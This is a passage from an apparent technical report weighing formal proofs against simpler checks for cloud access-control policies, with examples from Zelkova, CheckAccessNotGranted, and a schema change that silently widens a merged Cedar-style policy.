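A proof rests on so many assumptions that a company may doubt it is worth the trouble. In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik had built a simplified policy comparer around an SMT solver because some customers couldn't use Zelkova directly. Kaushik also wrote in the talk's abstract that a check is only as strong as its specification, and that comparing the permissiveness of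 two policies is an awkward way to state broad rules. AWS has since partly addressed the last problem with CheckAccessNotGranted, which lets customers list forbidden access directly. Kaushik still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools while being prudent about their value.

Evidence from real policies partly supports this view. S3 seldom needs a solver to recognise a safe bucket policy, and the strings in Huawei Cloud's policies fall into so few classes that an ordinary program could often try one request from every combination. However, a program that does this covers every possible request, so its result is still a proof. These findings are a better argument against using a solver for every policy than against seeking a guarantee.

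Simpler checks fail when the meaning of a policy depends on something that the reviewer isn't looking at. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a code-hosting site replaces two policies with one:

```
before   permit   action == writeRepository
         permit   action == triageRepository
after    permit   action in [writeRepository, triageRepository]
```

The versions are equivalent as long as neither action has others grouped under it. If somebody later adds an action to the schema as a member of `writeRepository`, the new policy permits it and the old policies don't. A test written before that addition would still pass, and a diff of the policies wouldn't reveal the problem because the edit is in the schema. The solver finds the difference in about 70 milliseconds, including the translation.

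Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight sets of example policies and found possible mistakes in three. That suggests such errors are common even in policies written as examples, but none of these cases is a breach that a proof would have prevented.

How much the AI developer would gain from a proof depends on the rule. If a single service control policy reserves K for Server, a careful engineer can check that statement by eye. But nobody can work out what each of 1,000 employees could reach through every chain of roles by reading the policies, and the answer may change with the next edit.
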